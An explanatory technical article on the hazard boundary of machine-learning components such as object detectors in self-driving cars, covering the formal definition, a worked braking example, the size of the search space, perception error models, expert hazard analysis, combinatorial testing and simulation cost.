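# The hazard boundary of a machine-learning component in an autonomous system, and why it is hard to find

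## What a hazard boundary is

The hazard boundary of a machine-learning component in an autonomous system separates the combinations of situation and component behaviour that keep the whole system safe from those that lead to a hazard. The usual example of such a component is the object detector of a self-driving car. The detector can miss a van parked on the far side of a wide road without causing harm, but if it misses a van standing in the car's own lane, the car may hit it. Engineers who know where the boundary is know which detector errors matter. They can then build a safety monitor that watches the component in operation and triggers a fallback, such as stopping on the shoulder, when the system approaches a dangerous combination.

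An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the decision without a person directing each step. In a self-driving car, perception software typically turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of surrounding objects, planning software chooses a path among them, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a typical vehicle architecture with eight separate computer-vision components in its perception software.

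A machine-learning component, or ML component, is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training. For example, a training procedure adjusts an object detector's parameters until its outputs match the labels that people have given to a large set of example images. No programmer writes the rules for telling a cyclist from a lamp post. The National Academies point out that the training examples take the place of a written specification, and that they always leave gaps because nobody can collect an image of every situation. They conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that the designers of the surrounding system have to allow for the errors.

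### Hazards, scenarios and the operational design domain

Safety engineers use the word "hazard" more narrowly than most people do. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. A loss is the harm itself, such as an injury or a wrecked vehicle. A car that follows too closely is in a hazardous state even if the driver ahead speeds up and no crash occurs. Brake failures and detector errors are possible causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves, because each describes one part and leaves open what the whole vehicle does.

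A safety requirement is the opposite of a hazard, a condition that the whole system must meet. For the car that follows too closely, the requirement could be to stay at least 1.5 m from any vehicle in front. Experiments on hazard boundaries treat a violation of such a requirement as a stand-in for the hazard, because measuring a distance in a simulated drive is far easier than working out what would have happened in the worst-case surroundings.

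A scenario is the situation in which the system operates. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving scenario by the time of day, the weather, the map, the car's starting point, destination and target speed, the number of pedestrians, and the number and positions of other vehicles. The formal statement of the problem below comes from the same paper.

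Designers state the operating conditions for which they designed a system, called its operational design domain, and do not promise that it will work in every scenario. These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic, according to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body. A driver-assistance system's domain might be freeways in daytime and good weather. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

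The hazard boundary differs from the edge of the operational design domain. Designers choose the domain and write it down, but someone has to find the hazard boundary because it depends on how the system behaves. It can run through the middle of the domain, since a domain such as highway driving at 90 km/h can include different weather, road curves and amounts of traffic. If it does, the developers have to improve the system or, as the York guidance allows, narrow the domain.

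### Why accuracy does not settle safety

A component's accuracy alone does not determine whether the system is safe, so engineers cannot establish that a car is safe by testing only its detector. Sharifi and colleagues give a simple example in which a car's detector mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian, and the car stops. Any test of the detector would count this as a misclassification, even though the car did what it should.

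A detector that scores well but is still unsafe is more worrying. The common scores are precision (the share of reported objects that really exist), recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports) and the F1-score, which combines the two. All of them count errors without regard to where the errors fall. According to *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception systems, a detector with high marks on all three can still produce the misdetections that lead to severe accidents. Measures of position have a similar weakness. The standard one, intersection over union, divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) presents two predictions that have the same intersection over union, although one is safer. This can happen because a box that places the car ahead a metre too near can overlap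 the true box as much as one that places it a metre too far, but only the second encourages late braking.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, makes an older argument that is not specific to machine learning: reliability and safety are different properties, and neither implies the other. A part is reliable if it meets its stated requirements over time, and it fails if it does not. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it is a property of the system. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the leg sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as specified, and shut down the engines, about 40 m above the surface according to Leveson and Thomas. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had not foreseen how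 the two would interact. Leveson calls losses of this type component interaction accidents. She also gives the everyday example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front, where nobody would say that the brakes had failed.

Leveson's distinction is harder to apply to machine learning, because a component fails in her sense only if it violates a requirement. Most software has written requirements, but an object detector has a set of labelled images instead. Whether a bounding box that is half a metre off counts as a failure depends on what the planning software does with it, so the detector has to be judged by its effect on the system.

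Simulations show that the danger of a perception error depends on the kind of error. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) bypassed the detector and altered the information that perception passes to the car's planning and control. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 8,695 undisturbed and 9,661 with one of six types of false perception. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delay and a drift in the angle at which objects appear all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position did not, although it did reduce the smallest distance between the car and its nearest neighbour. Whether linear drift is dangerous therefore depends partly on the requirement. These runs give little evidence that it breaks a requirement to avoid collisions, though they do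 not show that it is harmless, and it might well break a requirement to keep a minimum gap.

All those runs took place at one intersection, so the ranking of error types may not hold elsewhere. A paper whose title might be shortened to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* supports this doubt. It finds that an error's importance depends on where and how fast the vehicle is driving.

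*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assigns the same probability of perception failure, either one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, to different driving states. The failures reduced safety more on the open road than at intersections when speed was high, and more at intersections when speed was low.

### The formal problem

If both the error and the situation matter, a description of what is dangerous has to include both. Sharifi and colleagues consider a car s with an ML component m, here an object detector that processes camera images. The car drives through a scenario u in a simulator for T time steps. They record the drive as a sequence Π of snapshots of the surroundings, e₁, e₂, …, e_T.

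The simulation runs the same loop at every time step. The car's camera takes an image of the current snapshot. The car's software prepares the image, for example by converting it to grey scale, and passes it to the detector as input. The detector outputs a set of boxes around the objects it has found. The rest of the software turns these boxes into driving commands, possibly together with information from other components. The simulator carries out the commands and computes the next snapshot.

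The component behaviour, B, is the sequence of the detector's input and output pairs during the run. Because the loop is closed, the inputs in this sequence depend on earlier outputs. If the detector misses a stopped van at one step, the car does not slow down, and the next image shows the van closer than it would if the car had slowed. A fixed collection of test images cannot reproduce this dependence, because the images stay the same whatever the detector outputs.

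It remains to say when a run counts as unsafe. For a safety requirement r, a function f(r, Π) measures how badly the run violates r, and the run violates the requirement if

f(r, Π) > ε,

where ε is a small threshold chosen in advance for that requirement. For a minimum distance, f has to grow as the gap shrinks, so one can take 1.5 m minus the smallest gap that occurred in the run. In their experiments Sharifi and colleagues check the gap at every time step and mark the run unsafe if it ever falls below 1.5 m. They arrived at this figure from a rule of thumb for drivers, who should be able to see the rear tyres of the car in front and a little asphalt when they stop behind it. A larger figure would have raised false alarms at every red light.

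A case is a pair (u, B) of one scenario and one component behaviour. Each case is a point in a space, and the test above labels it safe or unsafe. The hazard boundary is the border between the safe and unsafe points, and the practical task is to find as many cases close to it as possible. A clean border is a simplification, because neighbouring cases, and even repeated runs of the same case, can have different outcomes. Sharifi and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic border instead.

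### A braking example

A hypothetical example that can be solved by hand with elementary mechanics shows what a hazard boundary looks like. A car travels at v metres per second towards a stopped obstacle 40 m away. It brakes at 6 m/s² and must stop at least 1.5 m short of the obstacle, so it has 38.5 m in which to stop. Its detector reports the obstacle late, and the car keeps its speed until then. Everything else in the car works perfectly and without delay.

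During the delay the car covers v × delay metres. Braking from speed v at 6 m/s² takes a further v²/12 metres. The car keeps the requirement as long as the two distances together do not exceed 38.5 m, so

longest safe delay = (38.5 − v²/12) / v.

In the formal problem, the speed is part of the scenario and the delay summarizes the component's behaviour. The violation measure f is v × delay + v²/12 − 38.5, with ε set to zero. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a slippery road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s².

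| Speed | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Longest safe delay at 6 m/s² | Longest safe delay at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 2.1 m | 7.3 s | 6.9 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 3.0 s | 2.2 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.8 m | 1.3 s | 0.07 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 0.26 s | none |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 52.1 m | none | none |

The boundary is a curve in speed and delay, so no single limit on the delay can replace it. A rule that the detector may be at most one second late would accept a car travelling at 20 m/s that hits the obstacle, and it would reject a car travelling at 10 m/s that could still stop with two more seconds of delay. Above about 21.5 m/s, even an instant report comes too late, and a better detector would help only if its range exceeded 40 m. On the slippery road the whole curve drops, so adding grip as a third variable turns the boundary into a surface.

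Changing the requirement also moves the hazard boundary. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies an automatic emergency braking system and uses a minimum distance of 5 m in its introductory example. With that minimum, the longest safe delay at 15 m/s falls from 1.3 to 1.1 seconds.

A single delay describes little of what a detector does over a whole drive. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped car, and software called a tracker remembers the objects that the detector has found. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and by a physics calculation, five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the stopped car in every second image, its recall is only 50%, but the tracker never drops the car. A detector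 that misses it in 14 of 1,400 images has a recall of 99%, but the moving car crashes if those 14 misses come in a row at the wrong moment. This is why the formal problem keeps the whole sequence of inputs and outputs instead of reducing it to an error rate.

### The boundary of one component and the boundary for any component

The phrase "the hazard boundary of an ML component" has two readings, which lead to different results. On the narrower reading, the component is a single detector with fixed parameters. Chance aside, this detector gives the same outputs whenever the scenario is the same, so the boundary separates the scenarios it handles safely from those it does not. Sharifi and colleagues observe that the earlier methods they review all target this kind of boundary.

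A hazard boundary becomes outdated when developers retrain the component. Suppose the detector in the braking example is always exactly one second late. The car is then safe up to about 16.3 m/s, which is the detector's boundary. If the developers retrain the detector and cut the delay to half a second, the boundary moves to about 18.7 m/s. In a simulator, where no formula gives the answer, they would have to repeat the entire search. Retraining is routine, and the National Academies regard it as a requirement for systems in open surroundings. Such systems will meet kinds of vehicles and objects that were absent from their training data, and will have to learn them.

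On the wider reading, which Sharifi and colleagues adopt, the boundary covers every behaviour that any component might show. In the braking example, this is the full curve. Retraining the detector doesn't change the curve. It moves the detector's horizontal line in the same diagram from one second to half a second, so the line crosses the curve at a different limiting speed.

The curve depends on everything else in the car. Stronger brakes, or planning software that slows down whenever the view is poor, would move it. A boundary of the wider kind therefore still holds if the detector changes, but not if anything else in the car does. This is a real restriction in a car whose planner is also trained.

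Dreossi and colleagues had earlier used a coarser method that does not depend on a particular component. They analyse the system twice, once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Let U⁺ be the set of conditions under which the system meets its requirement with the first classifier, and U⁻ the set under which it does so with the second. In the notation of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), the "region of uncertainty" is the difference U⁺ \ U⁻, the conditions that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second. The component decides the outcome only in this region, so Dreossi and colleagues look for the real classifier's mistakes only there, then test those mistakes in the complete system.

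For the obstacle at 40 m, a perfect detector keeps the car safe up to 21.5 m/s and a detector that never reports anything keeps it safe at no speed, so the region covers every speed up to 21.5 m/s. The hazard boundary adds the latest safe detection time at each speed, which the region leaves out. The method also assumes that a component that is always wrong is the worst one possible. This is true in the braking example but not necessarily in general, since an intermittent detection may disrupt a planner more than no detection.

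A drawback of the wider boundary is that it takes in behaviour that no real component may ever show. At 5 m/s the curve lies at a delay of 7.3 seconds, by which time the obstacle is less than 4 m away and fills much of the image. A working detector would be very unlikely to miss it for that long. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge such "unfeasible-in-practice" behaviour, but argue that it is hard to rule out beforehand and does no harm, since a system in operation will never reach that part of the space. This seems right for a safety monitor, which will never raise an alarm over behaviour that never occurs. The argument is less persuasive for the search, because simulating impossible behaviour leaves fewer simulations for the errors that detectors do make.

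## What can vary, and how large the space becomes

A program that searches for the hazard boundary must represent each case as a list of numbers, and it cannot find an error that those numbers cannot express. Sharifi and colleagues study the camera-based object detector in Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, which they run in the driving simulator CARLA. They describe each case with 29 numbers, seven for the scenario and 22 for the detector's outputs.

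### The scenario

The seven scenario numbers describe the curve of the road, its length, the car's start and end points on the map, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. Some are quantities, and others are whole-number codes that the program assigns to options on a list, such as 0 for a clear noon and 1 for a rainy sunset.

A more detailed scenario takes more numbers to describe. CARLA has ten weather parameters, including cloudiness, fog density and the height of the sun, and presets that set all ten at once. Sharifi and colleagues vary only the preset. Replacing it with the ten parameters would lengthen the list from 29 numbers to 38. The search could then find that fog is dangerous only when the sun is low, which it cannot do if no preset combines fog with a low sun.

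The operational design domain shrinks the space by fixing some numbers and narrowing the range of others. A domain of highway driving at 90 km/h fixes the target speed, and a daytime domain limits the angle of the sun. The experiments with Pylot use urban driving, where fewer numbers are fixed.

### The component's outputs

The search varies only the component's outputs. The scenario and earlier outputs determine the inputs, so a program that also chose the inputs freely would produce contradictions. The program therefore sets the detector's outputs, the simulator computes the images, and the program stores both for later use in a safety monitor.

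In such a run, the program passes its own boxes to the rest of Pylot, which predicts how the objects will move and plans a path around them. The run does not use the real detector, so the resulting boundary does not depend on any particular detector.

The most general way to write the outputs would be a free box for every object in every frame. A box needs four numbers, for its left, right, top and bottom edges, so two objects over 100 frames would take 800 numbers. Sharifi and colleagues let the search choose every box in their first trials, and the boxes wandered about the image with no consistent direction. They therefore reduced each object to 11 numbers: a label (pedestrian or vehicle), the time at which the object appears, the time at which it disappears, and the four edges of its box at each of those two times. In between, every edge moves at a constant rate. For the left edge,

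x(t) = x_start + (x_end − x_start) × (t − t_start) / (t_end − t_start).

If the left edge is at pixel 300 at step 20 and pixel 400 at step 60, it is at pixel 350 at step 40. The experiments allow at most two objects, which gives 7 + 2 × 11 = 29 numbers.

Linear interpolation can make an object's box too tall during an approach, because the height of an object in a camera image is inversely proportional to its distance. Suppose a car approaches a stopped van at constant speed, from 40 m away to 10 m. The first box is 25% as tall as the last. Halfway through, the van is 25 m away and its true box is 40% as tall as the last, but the interpolated box is 62.5% as tall. A planner that judged distance by height alone would place the van at 16 m. The code therefore cannot express a perfect detector during an approach. The closest it can come is a detector that makes the van seem too near for a while,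 which encourages early braking. An extra box in the middle would reduce the error but add five numbers per object.

### Counting the cases

The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. If each of the 29 numbers can take only three values, there are 3²⁹, or about 7 × 10¹³, cases.

| Values per number | Scenario alone (7 numbers) | Outputs alone (22 numbers) | Both (29 numbers) |
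|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 4.2 million | 540 million |
| 3 | 2,187 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 78,125 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁷ | 10²² | 10²⁹ |

Many of these combinations are impossible. The left edge of a box must lie to the left of its right edge, the top must lie above the bottom, and an object has to appear before it disappears. Each object has five such pairs of numbers. If each number can take three values, only three of a pair's nine settings are in the right order. The label also has only two values. About 500 million cases remain. At five minutes per simulation, running them one after another would take about 4,900 years.

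Even so, three values per number are far too few, because they allow the edge of a box to lie only at the left border of the image, in the middle or at the right border. With ten values per number, about 10²⁴ possible cases remain.

A search has to cover combinations of scenarios and outputs, because neither is dangerous by itself. In the braking example, the same one-second delay was safe at one speed and unsafe at another. If one could search the scenarios and outputs separately, the count would be much smaller, because the two columns of the table would add instead of multiplying.

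The intersection simulations by Nascimento and colleagues show the same dependence. When the false perception removed or invented the first of the crossing cars, the odds of a collision were about six times those in undisturbed runs. When it removed or invented the third car, the odds fell to about a quarter. All the traffic came from the left, and turning the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while the same turn to the left made no significant difference. Nascimento and colleagues expect other starting positions or speeds to change the results. Sharifi and colleagues do divide the list in two for their search, but they judge each half only by how it performs in combination with the other.

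### Errors that the 29 numbers cannot express

In this code, an object appears once, stays for an unbroken stretch of time and disappears. Real detectors flicker, losing an object for a frame or two and then finding it again. *Albireo* (2026), which proposes a way to run video detectors on small devices, describes how a single missed frame can cause a longer gap in the output. The tracker may delete its record of the object after the miss. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker opens a tentative record and reports nothing until that record has gathered several detections. *Albireo* therefore keeps the old box for up to two frames. Keeping it for five or eight frames lowered accuracy in pilot tests, because outdated boxes stayed in the output.

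Even a brief gap in detection can matter. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway runs in which the car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The car had detected the vehicle again before these collisions, but its controller treated it as a new object. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the distance between the vehicles fell below a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the error.

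The 29 numbers can describe one such gap if both objects represent the same vehicle, one before the gap and one after. They then can't describe any other road user or a second gap. The runs by Nascimento and colleagues suggest that this limitation matters. Errors that came and went from one moment to the next multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3, compared with 3.9 for errors that lasted the whole run.

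The code also has no link between weather and detection. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) finds that, of the weather parameters, fog density and the height of the sun affect detection most. The search, however, can pair dense fog with perfect detection as readily as with no detection, because the program sets the detector's outputs regardless of the weather. Fog can therefore affect a run only through other parts of the car. This is acceptable for a boundary that should cover any detector, since some future detector may see well in fog. But the result doesn't show which cases near the boundary a real car is likely to meet.

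### Models of a real detector's errors

A perception error model imitates the errors of an existing system instead of allowing every possible error. It takes the true list of surrounding objects from the simulator and returns the list that the perception software would probably have reported. In symbols, if W is the true surroundings and E the error,

PEM(W) = W + E,

and the work lies in giving E the right distribution. After experiments with hand-made models in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the same group fitted one to data. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, played 1,000 recorded street scenes to the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They compared its reports with the annotations in the dataset.

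They divide the area around the car into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 m deep, distinguish four levels of visibility in each, and estimate seven parameters for every combination. Five describe position errors: the average error in distance and in direction, the spread of each, and the correlation between them. The other two are the probability that the software detects an object it detected one step earlier and the probability that it detects an object it missed one step earlier.

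The last two parameters let the model produce gaps of realistic length. Suppose one detector loses a visible object with probability 0.1 per step and recovers a lost one with probability 0.5. A second detector loses it with probability 0.01 and recovers it with probability 0.05. Both detect the object 83% of the time in the long run, but the average gap lasts two steps for the first detector and 20 for the second.

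Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for a camera alone, for lidar alone and for the full set of sensors, and ran each 500 times in three simulated street scenarios. With the camera model, the car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. It never came that close with the other two models. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but its large position errors caused the close approaches.

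An error model replaces the 22 output numbers with random draws, so the search varies only the scenario. The results then hold only for one perception system with one set of sensors, and developers have to refit the model and repeat the search after retraining the system. The model produces no phantom objects, because it only adds errors to objects that exist, and Piazzoni and colleagues leave weather to future work. Their annotations are half a second apart, so a gap that begins and ends between two annotations does not appear in the data.

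Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error*, argue that a simulator need not look realistic if its simulated perception is right and wrong in the same situations as the real one. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a standard image detector would find a given vehicle, using the vehicle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. On held-out data, the network scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of hits above misses, so a good part of what determines a miss is missing from those inputs. Innes and Ramamoorthy mention time of day, weather and reflections as likely factors. Their model also leaves out false detections of objects that aren't there.

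The probability of a long run of misses depends heavily on whether each frame's result is drawn independently or depends on the last one. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector with 99% accuracy that must miss an obstacle in 20 consecutive images to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If instead each miss makes a miss in the next image 80% likely, as it might if glare caused the first one, the probability is 0.01 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 1 in 7,000. Their network draws each result from the current situation alone, so it can produce long runs of misses only to the extent that its inputs account for them.

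Nascimento and colleagues avoid both extremes by using a predefined list of errors. They combine six error types, each with a few settings, with five probabilities and two kinds of persistence, for at most 200 variants in a single scenario. The list includes phantom objects and does not depend on any detector, but it contains only errors that someone thought of beforehand.

An error model could also be combined with a boundary that applies to any component. The boundary would show which outputs are dangerous, and the error model would show which of those a given detector is likely to produce. Retraining the detector would then require a new error model, which needs recorded images but no new driving simulations. Early screening might exclude many of the detector's errors from further analysis. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception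 Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of a missed object, and how much speed it would lose because of a phantom object. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose. They recommend these measures for screening, not as a substitute for testing the whole car.

### Hazard analysis by experts

Safety engineers had methods for finding hazards long before they could simulate a car, which raises the question of whether a search is necessary. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the parts of a design and asks what happens if a quantity is too high, too low, late or missing. STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, focuses on control. *From Hazard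 Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarizes it as listing losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, looking for unsafe control actions, and then asking what could cause them.

To find unsafe control actions, the analyst uses a checklist. An action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. For a car's braking, "cut short" quickly leads the analyst to consider a detector that loses the obstacle while the car is slowing down. The 29 numbers cannot represent this flicker. Hazard analysis can therefore reveal a dimension missing from those numbers, which a search over the existing dimensions cannot do.

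An analyst can conclude without a computer that late detection is hazardous, but analysis is much less help with quantities, such as how late is too late. The limit of 1.3 seconds at 54 km/h came from a formula, and no such formula exists for a real car, where planning software reacts to every box. Sharifi and colleagues prefer a search for a similar reason. They argue, without testing it, that expert methods cannot cover all the ways hazards arise from interactions between components and from the opacity of trained ones. The Mars Polar Lander is an example of an interaction that capable engineers missed.

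Expert analysis is also slow, and Hong and colleagues propose using large language models for part of it. For an application that recommends hiking trails, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising the level of detail. One of the 50 is that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. A hazard in this form covers a whole region of cases, and even a longer list would not show where safe conditions end. Language models reduce the work of deciding which requirements and dimensions to include in a search, but people still have to judge which suggestions are relevant.

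### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing addresses the explosion more directly. It relies on the observation that most software failures require only a few particular values to occur together. If every failure depended on at most two of the 29 numbers, a tester could replace the 7 × 10¹³ cases with a smaller set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Such a set is called a covering array, and it can be smaller because each test covers 406 pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reports that covering arrays are the most common kind of test suite in the field.

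The saving is large. The table gives limits on the number of tests needed for 29 numbers with three values each, ignoring the impossible boxes. The lower limit is the number of value combinations for a single group of numbers, since each combination needs its own test. The upper limit comes from a standard argument about random tests. If a random set of tests of a given size is expected to miss fewer than one combination on average, some set of that size must contain them all.

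| Numbers that interact | Value combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least | Tests needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,654 | 9 | 70 |
| 3 | 98,658 | 27 | 305 |
| 4 | 1.9 million | 81 | 1,165 |
| 6 | 346 million | 729 | 14,325 |

NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one or two parameters caused most of the failures in the ordinary software applications it examined, and that progressively fewer failures involved three, four or more. According to slides by Kuhn (2016), which cover software such as browsers, servers and databases, nobody had seen a failure involving more than six variables. If the same limit held for the 29 numbers, fewer than 15,000 simulations would expose every type of failure on the grid.

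There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out that testers can never know in advance how many parameters must interact to trigger all the faults. They also note that a continuous quantity has to be divided into classes whose members are equivalent. To divide it correctly around a hazard boundary, the tester would already have to know where the boundary is. For example, delays of between one and two seconds would form a convenient class, but at 54 km/h some of them are safe and others are not.

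The number of interacting factors also depends on how the case is encoded. Suppose the detector makes a stopped van look too far away between the fifth and the eighth second. The encoding used by Sharifi and colleagues needs six numbers for this, not counting those for the scenario: the times of appearance and disappearance, and the positions of the bounding box's top and bottom edges at each of those times. An encoding with one number each for the distance error, its start and its duration would need three. The evidence on ordinary software concerns settings and inputs that programmers had defined as separate parameters, and the edges of a box are hardly separate in that sense.

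Current work on driving uses combinatorial testing mainly to choose starting points. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers combinations of two or three influential factors and adds further tests near known limits. It also recommends using what engineers know about which changes make driving harder, such as that a slippery road is never less demanding than one with more grip. This can eliminate many cases, because a car that fails on a good road does not need to be tested on ice. Assuming a direction is riskier for perception errors. In the runs by Nascimento and colleagues, a blind strip 50 degrees wide multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.1 and one 60 degrees wide by 5.3, so the wider strip did not appear to be worse. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure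 in which combinatorial testing selects intervals, random sampling picks values within them, and a clustering program groups the dangerous results.

A covering array is also designed to include each combination at least once, not to locate a boundary. *TestifAI* (2026) criticizes existing uses of covering arrays in deep learning for aiming at coverage without modelling how the factors jointly affect behaviour. A failed test shows that an unsafe region exists, but finding how far the region extends requires running many more cases around that failure.

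### When one network drives the car

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands, without a separate detector that passes a list of objects to a planner. End-to-end designs were already prominent when Sharifi and colleagues ran their experiments. Pylot was then the only top system on CARLA's public leaderboard built from separate components.

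The code with 11 numbers per object is useless for such a car, because no part of the car uses a list of boxes that the program could replace. The error menu of Nascimento and colleagues has the same limitation, because they insert errors at the interface between perception and control. Some networks output boxes as well as the path so that engineers can see what the networks detect, but changing these boxes affects the drive only if the part that plans the path also takes them as input.

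One can still define a hazard boundary by treating the whole network as the component. Sharifi and colleagues intend their method for planning and control components as well as perception, and they mention a steering-angle estimator that outputs a single number. The list of numbers might even become shorter, since steering and acceleration at five moments, with interpolation in between, take 10 numbers instead of 22. But the boundary then separates safe manoeuvres from unsafe ones, and whether a manoeuvre is safe depends largely on mechanics and on where the other road users are. One can no longer tell from the boundary which perception errors lead to an unsafe manoeuvre.

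To study those mistakes, the tester has to alter the camera images. A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels holds 1.44 million numbers, so in practice the tester would vary a few properties, such as fog, glare or dirt on the lens, and run the network on the altered images. This search over scenarios covers only one fixed network, so its result becomes obsolete when the network is retrained.

Some methods do not need the interface. *WM-Cov* (2026), which measures how thoroughly a set of simulated drives tests a car, classifies each drive by where it takes place, how the road users interact, what they do and how it ends. It counts pairs of these categories as well as single ones, because driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour. An observer can record all of this from outside the car. A safety monitor inside the car has a harder task, because it must compare the planned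 path with the surrounding objects and, without a detector's list, must find those objects itself.

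## What each simulation costs, and how the cost is cut

The general way to find out whether a case is safe, however it is described, is to simulate the whole car driving through it, because each detector output affects the images that follow. If the car breaks the 1.5 m limit after ten seconds, the simulation can stop there, but a simulation must run to the end before it counts as safe.

Each time step depends on the one before, so adding computers does little to shorten a single run, though it allows more runs at the same time.

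### Where the time goes

At every step, a detailed simulator such as CARLA moves the vehicles according to a physical model and generates the camera images or lidar points that the car's sensors would record. The driving software then processes this data, predicts how the other road users will move and plans a path. A simple simulator skips much of this work. It gives the planner the true positions of all objects and replaces the physics of the car with a "bicycle model", which treats the car as one front and one rear wheel joined by a rigid bar.

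Switching to a simple simulator saves less time than one might expect. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems, each in a detailed simulator and a simple one. Autoware Mini is a complete driving system that the University of Tartu uses on a test car, and FrenetiX is path-planning software from the Technical University of Munich. In a scenario with a crossing pedestrian, a test of Autoware Mini took an average of 30 seconds in the detailed simulator CARLA and 16 seconds in the simple one. A highway test of FrenetiX took an average of 320 seconds in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and 80 seconds in the simple simulator CommonRoad. These averages include the overhead of the search program. Much of the remaining time probably goes to the planning software, which has to run in either simulator.

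### The price of one search

In 2023, Sharifi and colleagues ran searches of 1,300 simulations each, with each simulation taking about five minutes. A search would have taken four and a half days if the simulations had run one after another, but took about two and a half with two running in parallel. They compared three search methods and repeated each ten times, so the whole experiment took more than 1,800 hours, or 75 days. They used only a PC with a consumer graphics card and a rented cloud machine. More machines would have finished the experiment sooner without reducing the amount of computing.

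The time each simulation takes also limited the experiments. The researchers repeated each search ten times instead of the usual thirty, and tested only one driving system, in urban traffic. They tuned their method's settings on two mathematical test problems because tuning them on the driving system would have taken too long.

At five minutes per run, the full three-value grid of 7 × 10¹³ cases would take about 650 million years. Random testing is no way out if failures are rare. Suppose that a developer wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one drive in a million. If the true failure probability is p, the probability that n independent drives all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to fall to 0.05 at p = 10⁻⁶, which requires

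n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million

drives without a single failure. They would take about 28 years in sequence, and at the end the developer would know a limit on the failure rate but nothing about where the boundary lies.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is trained to predict what a simulation would show. The tester first runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, then uses them to train the model to predict a result, such as the smallest gap, from the numbers that describe the case. The model takes a fraction of a second per case, so a search can screen many candidates and simulate only the promising ones. SAMOTA (2022), by Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, is an early example for driving systems. It combined surrogate models with a search that pursues several objectives at once. Shin and Briand later worked on the hazard boundary with Sharifi.

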